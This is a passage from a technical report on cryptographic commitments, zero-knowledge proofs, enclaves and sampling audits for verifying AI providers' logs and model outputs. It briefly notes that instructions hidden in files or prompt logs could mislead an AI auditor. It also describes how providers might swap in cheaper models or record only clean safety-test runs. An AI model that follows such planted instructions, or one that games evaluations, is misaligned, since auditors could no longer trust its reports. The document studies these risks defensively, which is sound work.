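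A large group does not prevent cheating if the provider chose h itself. The provider could pick x, set h = g<sup>x</sup>, and open every commitment to any value it liked, and nobody could tell by looking at h. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants choose them together with a coin-flipping protocol. A common method today is to compute h by hashing a public phrase into the group, which an auditor can repeat.

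Hiding does not depend on who chose h, as long as h belongs to the group and is not 1. If h were 1, C would equal g<sup>m</sup>, and a reader could test guesses as with a plain hash. An auditor could therefore choose h without putting users' privacy at risk, although everyone else would have to trust the auditor not to share the logarithm with the provider.

The provider must also draw a fresh r for every commitment. If two commitments share an r, dividing one by the other gives g<sup>m−m′</sup>, which a reader can use to guess the difference between the values. If the provider derives every r from one master secret to save storage, an adversary with unlimited computing power could search for that secret, so the hiding is no longer perfect.

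### Adding values without opening them

Multiplying two commitments adds their contents:

g<sup>m₁</sup>h<sup>r₁</sup> × g<sup>m₂</sup>h<sup>r₂</sup> = g<sup>m₁+m₂</sup>h<sup>r₁+r₂</sup>.

A provider can use this to prove how many requests its system refused. Suppose a toy log has three records, and the provider has published a commitment to each refusal flag:

| Record | Refusal flag m | r | Published C |
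|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The provider reveals only the bottom row's m and r. The auditor multiplies 9, 16 and 2 to get 12 modulo 23, then computes 4<sup>2</sup> × 9<sup>10</sup> and gets 12 again. The auditor learns that the system refused two of the three requests, but not which two. For a million records, the provider would still reveal only two numbers, but the auditor would need all million commitments. A Merkle root over the commitments is not enough, because it cannot be used to add up the values.

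Raising a commitment to the power a multiplies the committed value by a, so the provider can also prove weighted totals. It could prove the sum of all risk scores, and the auditor could divide that by the number of records to get the average.

An auditor can check that two commitments hold the same value by dividing one by the other. If m is the same in both, the m terms cancel, leaving C/C′ = h<sup>r−r′</sup>. The provider reveals r − r′, which contains no information about m, and the auditor checks the equation. In the toy log, records 1 and 3 both hold a refusal. The provider reveals 5 − 2 = 3, and the auditor confirms that 2 × 9<sup>3</sup> is 9 modulo 23.

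This lets a provider give each auditor a separate commitment to the same filter level and, only if the auditors ask, prove that the commitments match. A provider could also prove that a threshold stayed the same all day without revealing it. Pedersen did not know an efficient way to prove that two commitments hold different values, but later proof techniques can do this.

### Range proofs

The provider can falsify the refusal count. Suppose a system refused 600 of 1,000 requests and the provider wants to claim 900. It can set one record's refusal flag to 301 instead of 1. The commitments hide this perfectly, and the total still passes verification. The provider can also lower a total by setting a flag to q − 1, which acts as −1 in arithmetic modulo q.

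A range proof closes the loophole by showing that a committed number lies between two limits without revealing it. For a refusal flag, the provider proves that the value is 0 or 1. For larger numbers the simplest method works bit by bit. To prove that the example record's risk score, 94, is between 0 and 127:

1. The provider writes 94 in binary as 1011110, which has seven bits.
2. It makes a separate commitment to each bit and proves that each holds 0 or 1, without showing which.
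3. The auditor raises each bit's commitment to the power 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, according to its place, and multiplies the results. The provider has chosen the random numbers so that this product equals the original C.

Seven bits can only represent values up to 127. If the limit is 100, the provider gives a second proof for g<sup>100</sup>/C, which commits to 100 − m.

Range proofs can also compare two hidden numbers. Suppose the filter should refuse anything with a score of at least 0.90, and the provider wants to keep that threshold secret. Dividing the commitment to the score by the commitment to the threshold gives a commitment to the difference, here 4. A proof that the difference lies between 0 and 127 shows that the score reached the threshold. If the score were lower, the difference would wrap around to a very large number close to q, and the proof would be impossible.

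With a standard proof for each bit, this takes about 160 bytes per bit (32 for the commitment and 128 for the proof), or roughly 1.1 kilobytes for a risk score and 10 kilobytes for a 64-bit number. *Bulletproofs*, which eid-privacy's *Ped91 Commitments* lists among the systems built on Pedersen's scheme, are much smaller. Their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits, though the time to check one still grows in proportion to the number of bits. A proof for a 64-bit number takes less than a kilobyte.

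### Several fields and long texts

A provider can put several numbers into one commitment by using a separate base for each:

C = g₁<sup>m₁</sup>g₂<sup>m₂</sup> … g<sub>n</sub><sup>mₙ</sup>h<sup>r</sup>.

This vector form takes no more space than a commitment to one number, and a single r hides all the fields. It requires that nobody know how any of the bases relates to the others. Multiplying two vector commitments adds the committed values field by field, so the same million commitments could yield both the number of refusals and the sum of the risk scores.

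Opening a single field takes more work than with salted hashes. The provider reveals m₁, and the auditor divides C by g₁<sup>m₁</sup>. The result should be a commitment to the other fields, and the provider has to prove that it knows values that open it. The usual proof takes about 32 bytes per hidden field plus a small fixed amount.

Prompts and outputs can be too long to use as m, which must be smaller than q. With a q of about 256 bits, m can hold 31 bytes, or 31 plain English characters. The prompt in the example record has 29 characters and the refusal has exactly 31, so both just fit, but most real prompts would not.

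Software must not treat a longer text as a larger number. Powers repeat every q exponents, so m and m + q give the same commitment, just as 1 and 12 do in the toy group. A provider could therefore swap one text for another that differs by a multiple of q without knowing any logarithm.

One solution is to hash the text and commit to the digest. Hiding remains perfect, even for a text that anyone could guess, because C reveals nothing about the digest. Binding then depends on both the collision resistance of the hash function and the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem. The provider can also split the text into pieces and commit to them together using the vector form. A 2,000-character answer would need 65 pieces and 65 bases, but the provider could then prove facts about the text itself, which is harder when the commitment contains only a digest. Committing to each piece separately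 would reveal the text's approximate length.

### Size and speed

Pedersen estimated that computing a commitment takes fewer than two multiplications per bit of q, so fewer than 512 for a 256-bit q. This is possible because the provider can compute the product gh in advance and then process the bits of m and r together, with one squaring and at most one multiplication by g, h or gh per bit.

There are known shortcuts for computing logarithms modulo a prime, so p must be about 3,072 bits long, which makes each commitment 384 bytes. Most modern software instead uses groups whose members are points on an elliptic curve. The formula and the proofs are the same, but no comparable shortcut is publicly known for well-chosen curves, so a commitment needs only about 32 bytes, the same as a SHA-256 digest.

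A commitment on such a curve typically takes tens of microseconds. Committing to six fields in each of a million records would take one processor about five minutes. Salted hashes of the same fields would take 12 seconds at the speed Karamuk and colleagues measured on a laptop. A provider that runs a large model has enough computing power for either method.

### Pedersen commitments in AI audits

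The logging drafts by Kamimura, Emirdag, Mih and Farley all use hashes, but Pedersen commitments appear in research on auditing machine learning. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system for audits that keep the training data, the model and the user's input secret. Each user receives a receipt containing commitments to the training data, the model, the input and the answer. The user can later ask for an audit, for example to find out which parts of the input most influenced a decision. Several computers then run the audit jointly on data split between them, so that no single computer can read it.

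The audit is worthless if the model's owner submits a different model from the one that made the decision, so the computers have to check the submitted model against the receipt. Recomputing a hash on split data is very slow. Cerebro, an earlier system, avoids this by using Pedersen commitments to commit to each number in the model or dataset separately. The computers pick random multipliers, combine the published commitments with them, and jointly compute only one new commitment, to the same combination of the submitted numbers. If the owner has changed any number, the two results will almost certainly differ.

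Lycklama and colleagues tested a version of Cerebro's method against SHA-3 hashes and against their own design, which treats the whole list of numbers as one polynomial and commits to that. The extra time for training a model with three computers on a local network was:

| Model | Training alone | Added by Arc's method | Added by SHA-3 | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
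| LeNet, 431,000 parameters | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| AlexNet variant, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

The researchers extrapolated some of the larger figures. Pedersen commitments performed poorly, even though checking submitted data takes less computation with them than with hashing, except when the inputs are small. This is probably because the computers also had to commit to the finished model, jointly and one parameter at a time. Separate commitments to 3.9 million parameters also take up 125 megabytes of storage, even at 32 bytes each.

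A provider that logs its own records avoids both problems. It can see the data, so it doesn't need a joint computation, and each record has a few numbers instead of millions.

### What happens if the mathematics fails

If a commitment is perfectly hiding, someone with unlimited computing power can open it to a false value. Perfect hiding means that C is consistent with every possible value, so a second opening always exists, and enough computation will find it. A designer therefore has to choose which property, hiding or resistance to false openings, depends on an unproven assumption.

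Suppose somebody finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms in 2035. The contents of old Pedersen commitments would stay hidden, because their hiding does not depend on logarithms being hard to compute. But the provider could then open its 2026 commitments to any values. Recording the commitments in a Merkle tree or a transparency service would not prevent this, since the false opening matches the same C. Openings that an auditor checked and dated before 2035 would still be good evidence.

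A provider that expected its old commitments to stop binding could recommit to its records under a different scheme. But it could also alter a record when recommitting, then open the old commitment to match the altered record once it was able to. Someone would have to check that the old and new commitments agree while the old ones still bind.

The mildest way a hash function can fail is that someone learns to find collisions. A provider could then prepare two versions of a new record with the same digest and decide later which one to show. Commitments it made honestly before then would still hold, because altering an existing record means finding a second input that matches a fixed digest, which is harder. MD5 has been in this state for two decades.

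If that harder problem also became easy, old salted hashes would be as vulnerable to false openings as old Pedersen commitments. The hiding of salted hashes can fail separately, if someone finds a way to learn something about the data from the digests.

| What becomes possible | Pedersen commitment to a number | Salted hash |
|---|---|---|
| Computing discrete logarithms | Stays hidden, but anyone can open it falsely | No effect |
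| Finding hash collisions | No effect | New ones can have two openings, honest old ones still hold |
| Finding an input for a given digest | No effect | Old ones can be opened falsely too |
| Learning about the input from the digest | No effect | Contents of old ones may be exposed |

If the provider hashed a text and then made a Pedersen commitment to the digest, the second and third failures let the provider change the text, but none of the four failures reveals the text.

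A false opening matters only while someone still relies on the record, but exposing a prompt about an illness could harm the user decades later. This favours Pedersen commitments for private data that people will want to keep secret for longer than anyone will want to audit it. For a filter level, which is less private and more likely to be disputed, a salted hash is less risky in the long term.

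### Quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Someone with such a computer could open a Pedersen commitment to a false value, whether the commitment was made modulo a prime or on an elliptic curve, but could not learn the original value from the commitment.

Quantum computers would weaken salted hashes less. The best quantum search known takes roughly the square root of the number of possibilities in steps, so finding a 128-bit salt would take about 2<sup>64</sup> steps. These have to run largely one after another, which makes the search much harder than it sounds. A 256-bit salt raises the number of steps to 2<sup>128</sup>.

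Nobody has built such a computer, but US government policy already treats it as a threat. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) requires federal agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by 31 December 2030. A provider that follows Kamimura's suggestion of keeping the most demanding logs for at least five years would still hold those from 2026 after that date.

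### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

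Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name an affected algorithm and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) had already said it remained confident in those standards after assessing separate research by Anthropic.

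The official guidance does not fill the gap. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to remove several widely used methods but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. The NSA even suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Neither the agencies nor the two labs have confirmed this.

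Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the discoveries concern discrete logarithms. If they do, values hidden by Pedersen commitments would stay hidden, but binding would be in doubt. A provider choosing a scheme now can reasonably use Pedersen commitments for totals that an auditor will check within weeks, but relying on them alone for a dispute that might arise in five years would be unwise.

### Lattice-based alternatives

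NIST's post-quantum standards cover key exchange and digital signatures, so a provider cannot simply switch to a standard post-quantum commitment. Cryptographers have published several commitments based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the simplest kind, A and B are public tables of random numbers, and the provider computes

C = Am + Br mod q,

where m and r are now lists of small numbers. If r is long enough, C looks almost perfectly random whatever m is. Two different openings would give a list of small numbers, not all zero, that the tables turn into zeros. Finding such a list is a lattice problem for which no efficient quantum method is known at suitable sizes.

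Baum, Damgård, Lyubashevsky and colleagues published a more efficient version in 2018, and designers can adjust it to make either hiding or binding independent of computing power. Like Pedersen commitments, lattice commitments can be added together, but the small numbers they rely on grow with each addition, so the designer has to plan for the largest total. Each lattice commitment usually takes up several kilobytes instead of 32 bytes, so a million refusal flags would need gigabytes of storage instead of 32 megabytes.

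The 2018 design uses structured lattices, whose repeating patterns save space and time. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure and is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few for the algorithm to break the smallest versions of NIST's lattice standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only when the structured blocks are extremely large, whereas the standards use blocks of 256, 512 or 1,024.

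*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless said publicly that it was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. CIRG expects others to improve the attack. Its assessment covers encryption and signatures, so designers of lattice commitments would have to estimate the effect on their own block sizes. They could also use unstructured lattices, against which Anthropic found no better attack, but this would further increase size and reduce speed.

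CIRG also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, but combining commitments can weaken hiding. If a provider publishes both a Pedersen commitment and a salted hash of the same filter level, a false opening has to match both, so binding holds as long as either scheme is binding. But a reader trying to learn the filter level can attack whichever scheme hides it less well, so the filter level is only as well hidden as it would be with the salted hash alone.

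Halevi and Micali's hash-based commitment avoids that trade-off because its hiding does not depend on computing power either. It is also far smaller than most lattice commitments. But Halevi-Micali commitments cannot be added together, so a provider that used them for refusal flags would have to open every flag or use a much heavier proof to show how many requests its system refused.

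## Proving a fact about a committed record without opening it

Even if a provider has used salted hashes, it can prove, without opening any records, how many requests its system refused or that a hidden score exceeded a hidden threshold. To do this, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Range proofs on Pedersen commitments are usually zero-knowledge too, but general-purpose proof systems work with any commitment and any rule that a computer can check.

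### What the auditor sees

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the request in the example record scored high enough for the filter to refuse it. The provider has published separate salted hashes of the record's risk score and that day's threshold, and wants to keep both numbers secret.

| | |
|---|---|
| Public | C<sub>1</sub>, the commitment to this record's score; C<sub>2</sub>, the commitment to that day's threshold; the rule "score at least threshold" |
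| Secret | The score, 94, and its salt r<sub>1</sub>; the threshold, 90, and its salt r<sub>2</sub> |
| What the proof checks | H(r<sub>1</sub>, 94) = C<sub>1</sub>; H(r<sub>2</sub>, 90) = C<sub>2</sub>; 94 ≥ 90 |

The provider computes the proof from all these values. The auditor checks it using only the public ones.

A proof system is sound if a provider that doesn't know secret values passing all the checks cannot feasibly produce a proof that the auditor accepts. It is zero-knowledge if a program that has only the public values could produce a convincing imitation of everything the auditor sees. The auditor then cannot have learned anything from the proof except that the statement is true. (The program needs an advantage that real providers lack, such as choosing the auditor's random challenges in advance. Otherwise anyone could forge proofs.)

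Without the two hash checks, the proof would show only that the provider knows two numbers, one at least as large as the other. The commitment must also belong to the record in question. If the provider only had to prove that some record under the day's Merkle root had a high score, it could use the same record to answer every question. The proof should therefore cover the record's position in the log, and also a one-time number from the auditor if old proofs could be confused with new ones.

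Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, describe a similar trick with bills for AI services. A broker can charge a customer twice for one genuine call to a model and leave out another. Each receipt is valid and the total adds up. Their auditor therefore matches receipts to accepted calls one to one. Each proof has to satisfy two conditions, which in slightly simplified notation are

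R(x, w) = 1 and Open(C, w, r) = 1.

Here x is the public information, w the hidden data, R the rule, C the published commitment and r its salt.

The provider can put off computing proofs until after it has served users. In Du and colleagues' protocol, it commits to the hidden data in each receipt and proves facts about the data only if an audit takes place. In a test with eight calls, this cut the time the protocol took during service from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The provider must keep the data and the salts until the audit.

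### How a short proof can cover a long log

Many recent systems are built on the sumcheck protocol, which lets an auditor check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose a log has four records with refusal flags 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the provider claims three refusals:

1. The provider numbers the records (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The formula f(x, y) = 1 − y + xy gives the right flag for each, and the provider commits to it.
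2. The provider adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 1 + x. The auditor puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 2, and checks that they add up to 3.
3. The auditor picks a random x, say 5, for which 1 + x is 6. The provider sends f(5, y) = 1 + 4y. The auditor puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 1 and 5, and checks that they add up to 6.
4. The auditor picks a random y, say 3, for which 1 + 4y is 13. The provider proves the value of f at (5, 3) against its commitment, and the auditor checks that this is also 13.

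A provider that falsely claimed four refusals would have to send something other than 1 + x in step 2. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime or in a similar structure, and pick each challenge from an enormous set of values. A log of a million records takes 20 rounds.

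This simple version isn't zero-knowledge, because the expression 1 + x reveals that the system refused one of the first two requests and both of the last two. Zero-knowledge systems add random masks to hide such details.

A complete proof must also show that the flags in the formula match the published hashes, so the provider must prove that it computed each hash correctly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) measured 2.8 microseconds per step for BLAKE3, a modern hash function that needs one step for a short salted field. At that speed, a million flags would take about three seconds on one graphics processor. This estimate leaves out some other computation, and Solberg's system is not zero-knowledge, but the result suggests that a provider could produce proofs about a large log in a practical amount of time.

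### Proving that the model produced the record

The proof about the example record shows that the logged score reached the logged threshold, but not that the classifier produced the score or that the filter used the threshold. An employee could have typed in both numbers before the provider committed to them.

To rule out an invented score, the provider would have to commit to the classifier as well and prove that it gives 0.94 for the committed prompt. This may be practical for a small classifier. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that took 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server. Proving a chatbot's answer takes much more work, although the speed has improved quickly:

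| System | Model | Tokens per second | Hides the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 44 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 111 | Yes |

A token is a word or part of a word. The speeds are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things.

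Producing a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg puts the price of a proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or $64,000 for a million such requests. A provider is unlikely to pay this for every chat, but it could for the few that end in a dispute.

However, the provider would have to plan for this in advance. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg converts the model to whole numbers. Conversion changed a 32-billion-parameter model's first choice of next token at 13.7 per cent of positions in a standard text. Two other converted models lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A provider that served the original model in January therefore could not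 use Sable in June to prove what that model had answered.

Sable is also unsuitable for secret models, since Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Anthropic's FlashProve avoids this problem, but Solberg points out that by default its proofs check only one token, the model's most likely next one. They don't check the random choices that chatbots usually make between likely tokens, and an answer the provider cut short passes as a complete, shorter one.

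A much faster method commits to the intermediate values of a computation and opens a few of them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to these values for a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a computation with the same model. The auditor receives about 3.4 megabytes of data for one path through the network, including some of the model's weights. The method saves time by giving up secrecy and leaving most of the computation unchecked.

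All the proofs depend on unproven mathematical assumptions. zkLLM uses elliptic curves, so a fast way to compute discrete logarithms would let a provider prove false statements. Sable relies on hash functions, but its security analysis assumes that these behave like random oracles, which is the assumption that failed in Khovratovich and colleagues' attack. The software that implements a proof system can also have bugs. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof-checking language Lean, but only tested the programs that run it.

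### Auditing a random sample

Providers can reduce the cost by proving only a few answers, chosen by someone else. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use this to catch providers that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model:

1. The provider publishes a hash commitment to the model it claims to use, at full numerical precision.
2. With each answer, it returns a commitment to the model's logits, the scores from which it chose each token.
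3. An auditor sends questions that look like any other user's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who it is and asks for a proof.
4. The provider reruns the computation on the committed model, forcing it to choose the same tokens, and proves how far the new logits are from the committed ones.

Rounding causes smaller differences than switching to another model does. In tests, a single audit caught a smaller substitute model 42 to 99 per cent of the time. It caught the right model running at reduced precision only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of the time, but an auditor can run many audits. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and each audit catches 1 per cent of dishonest answers, about 3,000 audits give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms in a few thousand requests, so they estimated the false-alarm rate by extrapolation, at less than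 1 in 100,000 per request.

Honest providers lost at most 1 per cent of their serving capacity. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. The prototype ran the proof step inside an Intel processor's secure enclave, although the paper presents the method as needing no trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust Intel but would probably take longer.

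The provider has to make the commitment in step 2 before the auditor's request. Otherwise, it could run the real model just for the audit and give everyone else the cheap one. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, shows how this tactic defeats an earlier scheme. In Liu's scheme, the provider publishes a Merkle root over traces of the model's internal activity along with each answer, and the auditor then opens a random selection. The scheme detected all 17 substitutes in Liu's tests and slowed the model by at most 2.1 per cent when it handled 32 requests together. However, a provider could still run the real model in the background to make the commitments while showing users another model's answers, though it would gain little because it would have to pay for both.

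Random audits are less useful for disputes about one record. They can show that a provider usually runs the model it advertises, but not that a filter was on when somebody asked for a particular picture. Guo and colleagues also let the provider delete its logits after a deadline if nobody has asked for an audit. This data takes about a kilobyte per token, so keeping it for a million 500-token answers would require 500 gigabytes.

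Lycklama and colleagues' Arc, from 2024, lets users request an audit long after they receive an answer. In the researchers' tests, its commitments were up to 10,000 times faster than hashes and Pedersen commitments. At least one of the parties that jointly run an audit has to be honest, and some versions need an honest majority. Arc also identifies any party that stops an audit, because otherwise a company could block an embarrassing one and blame a technical fault.

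### Audits inside sealed hardware

An enclave can check a log faster than a zero-knowledge proof can, because it runs ordinary software. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so the computer's owner can't read it. It also hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key the manufacturer vouches for. Outsiders can use this signed report, called an attestation, to check which program will receive their data before they send it.

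*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gemini test that Google DeepMind ran with AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. In the general design, each side approves the other's code before it runs. Either side can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may only call functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

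The pilot did not fully follow this design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither read nor restrict. AVERI also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from source to confirm that it matched the published code.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the test, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the responses either. An enclave normally protects users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In this test, Google ran the cloud, owned the model and was the party that was not supposed to see the prompts, and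 its services signed and verified the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google looked, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, based on NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computation. According to MINT Research, AVERI graded the answers alone, gave Google a confidential report and took no payment. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

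Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues had earlier proposed, in *Attestable Audits*, using enclaves to let users verify that they are talking to a model that passed an audit. A program inside an enclave could also check old logs by reading the records, comparing them with the published commitments, and applying a rule such as "every score above the threshold led to a refusal". It would release only the result.

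#### Recording the tests themselves

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes its own safety test results, and outsiders can't tell whether it left out bad runs or tested a different version. A short proposal from August 2026 suggests three remedies:

1. Each version of a model carries a hash that identifies it, and runs in a way that others can later repeat exactly.
2. The company runs its safety tests inside an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
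3. The company deposits a copy of the model and commits in advance to when it will release it, for example once public models are at least as capable in every area of risk that it tracks.

After the release, anyone could check the copy against the hash and repeat the tests. Until then, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model gave particular answers.

The proposal is only an outline. It does not mention salts, so anyone who guessed a test question could confirm it from the hash. The enclave would also record only the tests run inside it, so a company could run the tests privately first, fix whatever failed, and then record a clean run. If public models never caught up in one area of risk, the company might never have to release its model.

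#### An AI auditor that answers yes or no

A proof or a simple program can check whether a score exceeds a threshold, but not whether a refusal was reasonable. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI auditor inside an enclave to answer questions that need judgement. The data owner hashes every file at the start, and the enclave stops the audit if a file no longer matches its hash. An outside party sends questions, and the auditor reads the files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The owner and the enclave both sign a running hash of everything they exchange.

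Rowstron tried this on 21 research projects to check whether each project's code did what its paper described. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong papers, the system reported a mismatch for all 21. It also detected that Rowstron's own software lacked the limit on questions described in a draft of the paper.

The system was less consistent on judgements such as whether the code was complete or of production quality. Although these questions had nothing to do with the papers, 18 of 63 answers changed between the two rounds. A signed transcript can prove which answer the AI auditor gave, but not that the answer was right.

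The prototype only simulated an enclave. It also sent file contents to Google's Gemini 3 Pro because smaller models that fit inside an enclave gave worse results. A provider would have to trust Google with its users' prompts, or wait for an enclave that can run a model of similar quality.

AI logs would raise two further problems. First, Rowstron's hashes fix the files only from the start of the audit, so a provider could edit them the day before. To prevent this, the enclave should check the files against commitments the provider published when it made the records. Second, the data owner can hide instructions to the AI auditor in the files, such as an order to report no problems. Rowstron relies on the signed transcript as evidence of this. But prompt logs are full of instructions to AI systems, many written by users trying to get around safeguards, so they could mislead the auditor even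 if the provider was honest.

### What each method requires people to trust

| | What the claim concerns | What the auditor has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Receipts and the calls behind them | Mathematics, or a chip maker in the enclave version | 8.65 milliseconds for eight calls, with proofs left for later |
| Solberg | The model's answer | Mathematics | 41 to 50 times the original computation |
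| Guo and colleagues | Which model usually answers | Intel, in the prototype, and a statistical test | Up to 1% of capacity, and 400 to 900 times the original computation for audited answers |
| Lycklama and colleagues | Training data, model and answer | At least one of the computers | Up to 11 minutes added to training |
| Trask and colleagues | The model's answers to new questions | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Under 5% extra computation |
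| Rowstron | The contents of committed files | A chip maker and the AI auditor's judgement | 20 to 85 minutes per audit |

The public can verify a cryptographic proof without trusting a chip maker, an advantage Xia and colleagues note. Proving a simple fact about a record takes so little computation that a provider has few reasons to use an enclave instead. Enclaves make more sense for tests of large secret models, where proofs are still slow, and for questions that nobody can write as a formula.

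### What repeated answers reveal

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, but an auditor who chooses enough statements can still work out the data. To find the risk score in the example record, an auditor could ask whether it is at least 50 and, if so, whether it is at least 75, halving the possibilities each time. Seven answers are enough to identify one of 101 possible scores, and 27 are enough for an eight-digit user identifier.

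Enclaves have the same problem. Rowstron limits each session to about 40 questions. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits of information, so a session reveals at most 80 bits. This protects a 256-bit key or a model's weights, but not the fields of an AI record, because 34 yes-or-no questions could reveal both the user identifier and the risk score. The limit also applies to each session separately, so a second auditor could continue where the first stopped.

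An auditor who knows the scores of several records from earlier openings can also work out a secret threshold, because each proof that one of those scores did or did not reach it narrows the range. Declining to answer gives little protection, since if the provider proves the statement for 999 records and refuses for one, the auditor can guess why. The time an answer takes may also reveal something, so Rowstron suggests making every reply take equally long, for example 20 minutes.

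A provider and an auditor could avoid most of this by agreeing before the audit on a fixed list of questions that includes none about identifiers, and by setting one limit on the total number of questions all auditors can ask about a record. Rowstron suggests letting the data's owner approve each question, but a provider could then block questions it would rather not answer.

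## Missing and false records, and what counts and times reveal

A proof or an enclave can only check the records it is given. A provider could publish valid commitments and still omit its most embarrassing requests from the log, record a refusal that never happened, or show a regulator one log and the public another. Each of these problems needs its own safeguard. A log complete enough to expose gaps also reveals to outsiders how much people use the system and when.

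### Counting attempts and outcomes

Kamimura's refusal log has a rule for finding gaps. The provider logs an ATTEMPT before any safety check begins, and every registered ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome, so that

attempts = denials + generations + errors.

Each outcome also names the ATTEMPT it belongs to, which lets an auditor match entries one by one as well as compare totals. Suppose an image generator receives ten requests in an hour, refuses six, fulfils three and crashes on one:

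| What the provider does | ATTEMPT | DENY | GENERATE | ERROR | Does the log pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything correctly | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Leaves out the outcome for one image | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | No, one attempt has no outcome |
| Adds a refusal that no request led to | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 | No, one outcome has no attempt |
| Gives one attempt two outcomes and another none | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | No, the totals agree but the matching fails |
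| Never logs one request that led to an image | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Logs that request, then removes both entries | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Records one image as a refusal | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The rule detects partial editing and many ordinary faults. An ATTEMPT with no matching outcome can be legitimate, since a human reviewer may still be considering the request. Kamimura asks providers to document how long outcomes can take. Without that figure, an auditor cannot tell a late entry from a missing one.

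Errors satisfy the rule without showing that a safeguard worked. Grok answered some of the Reuters reporters with generic errors, and a log full of such entries would pass.

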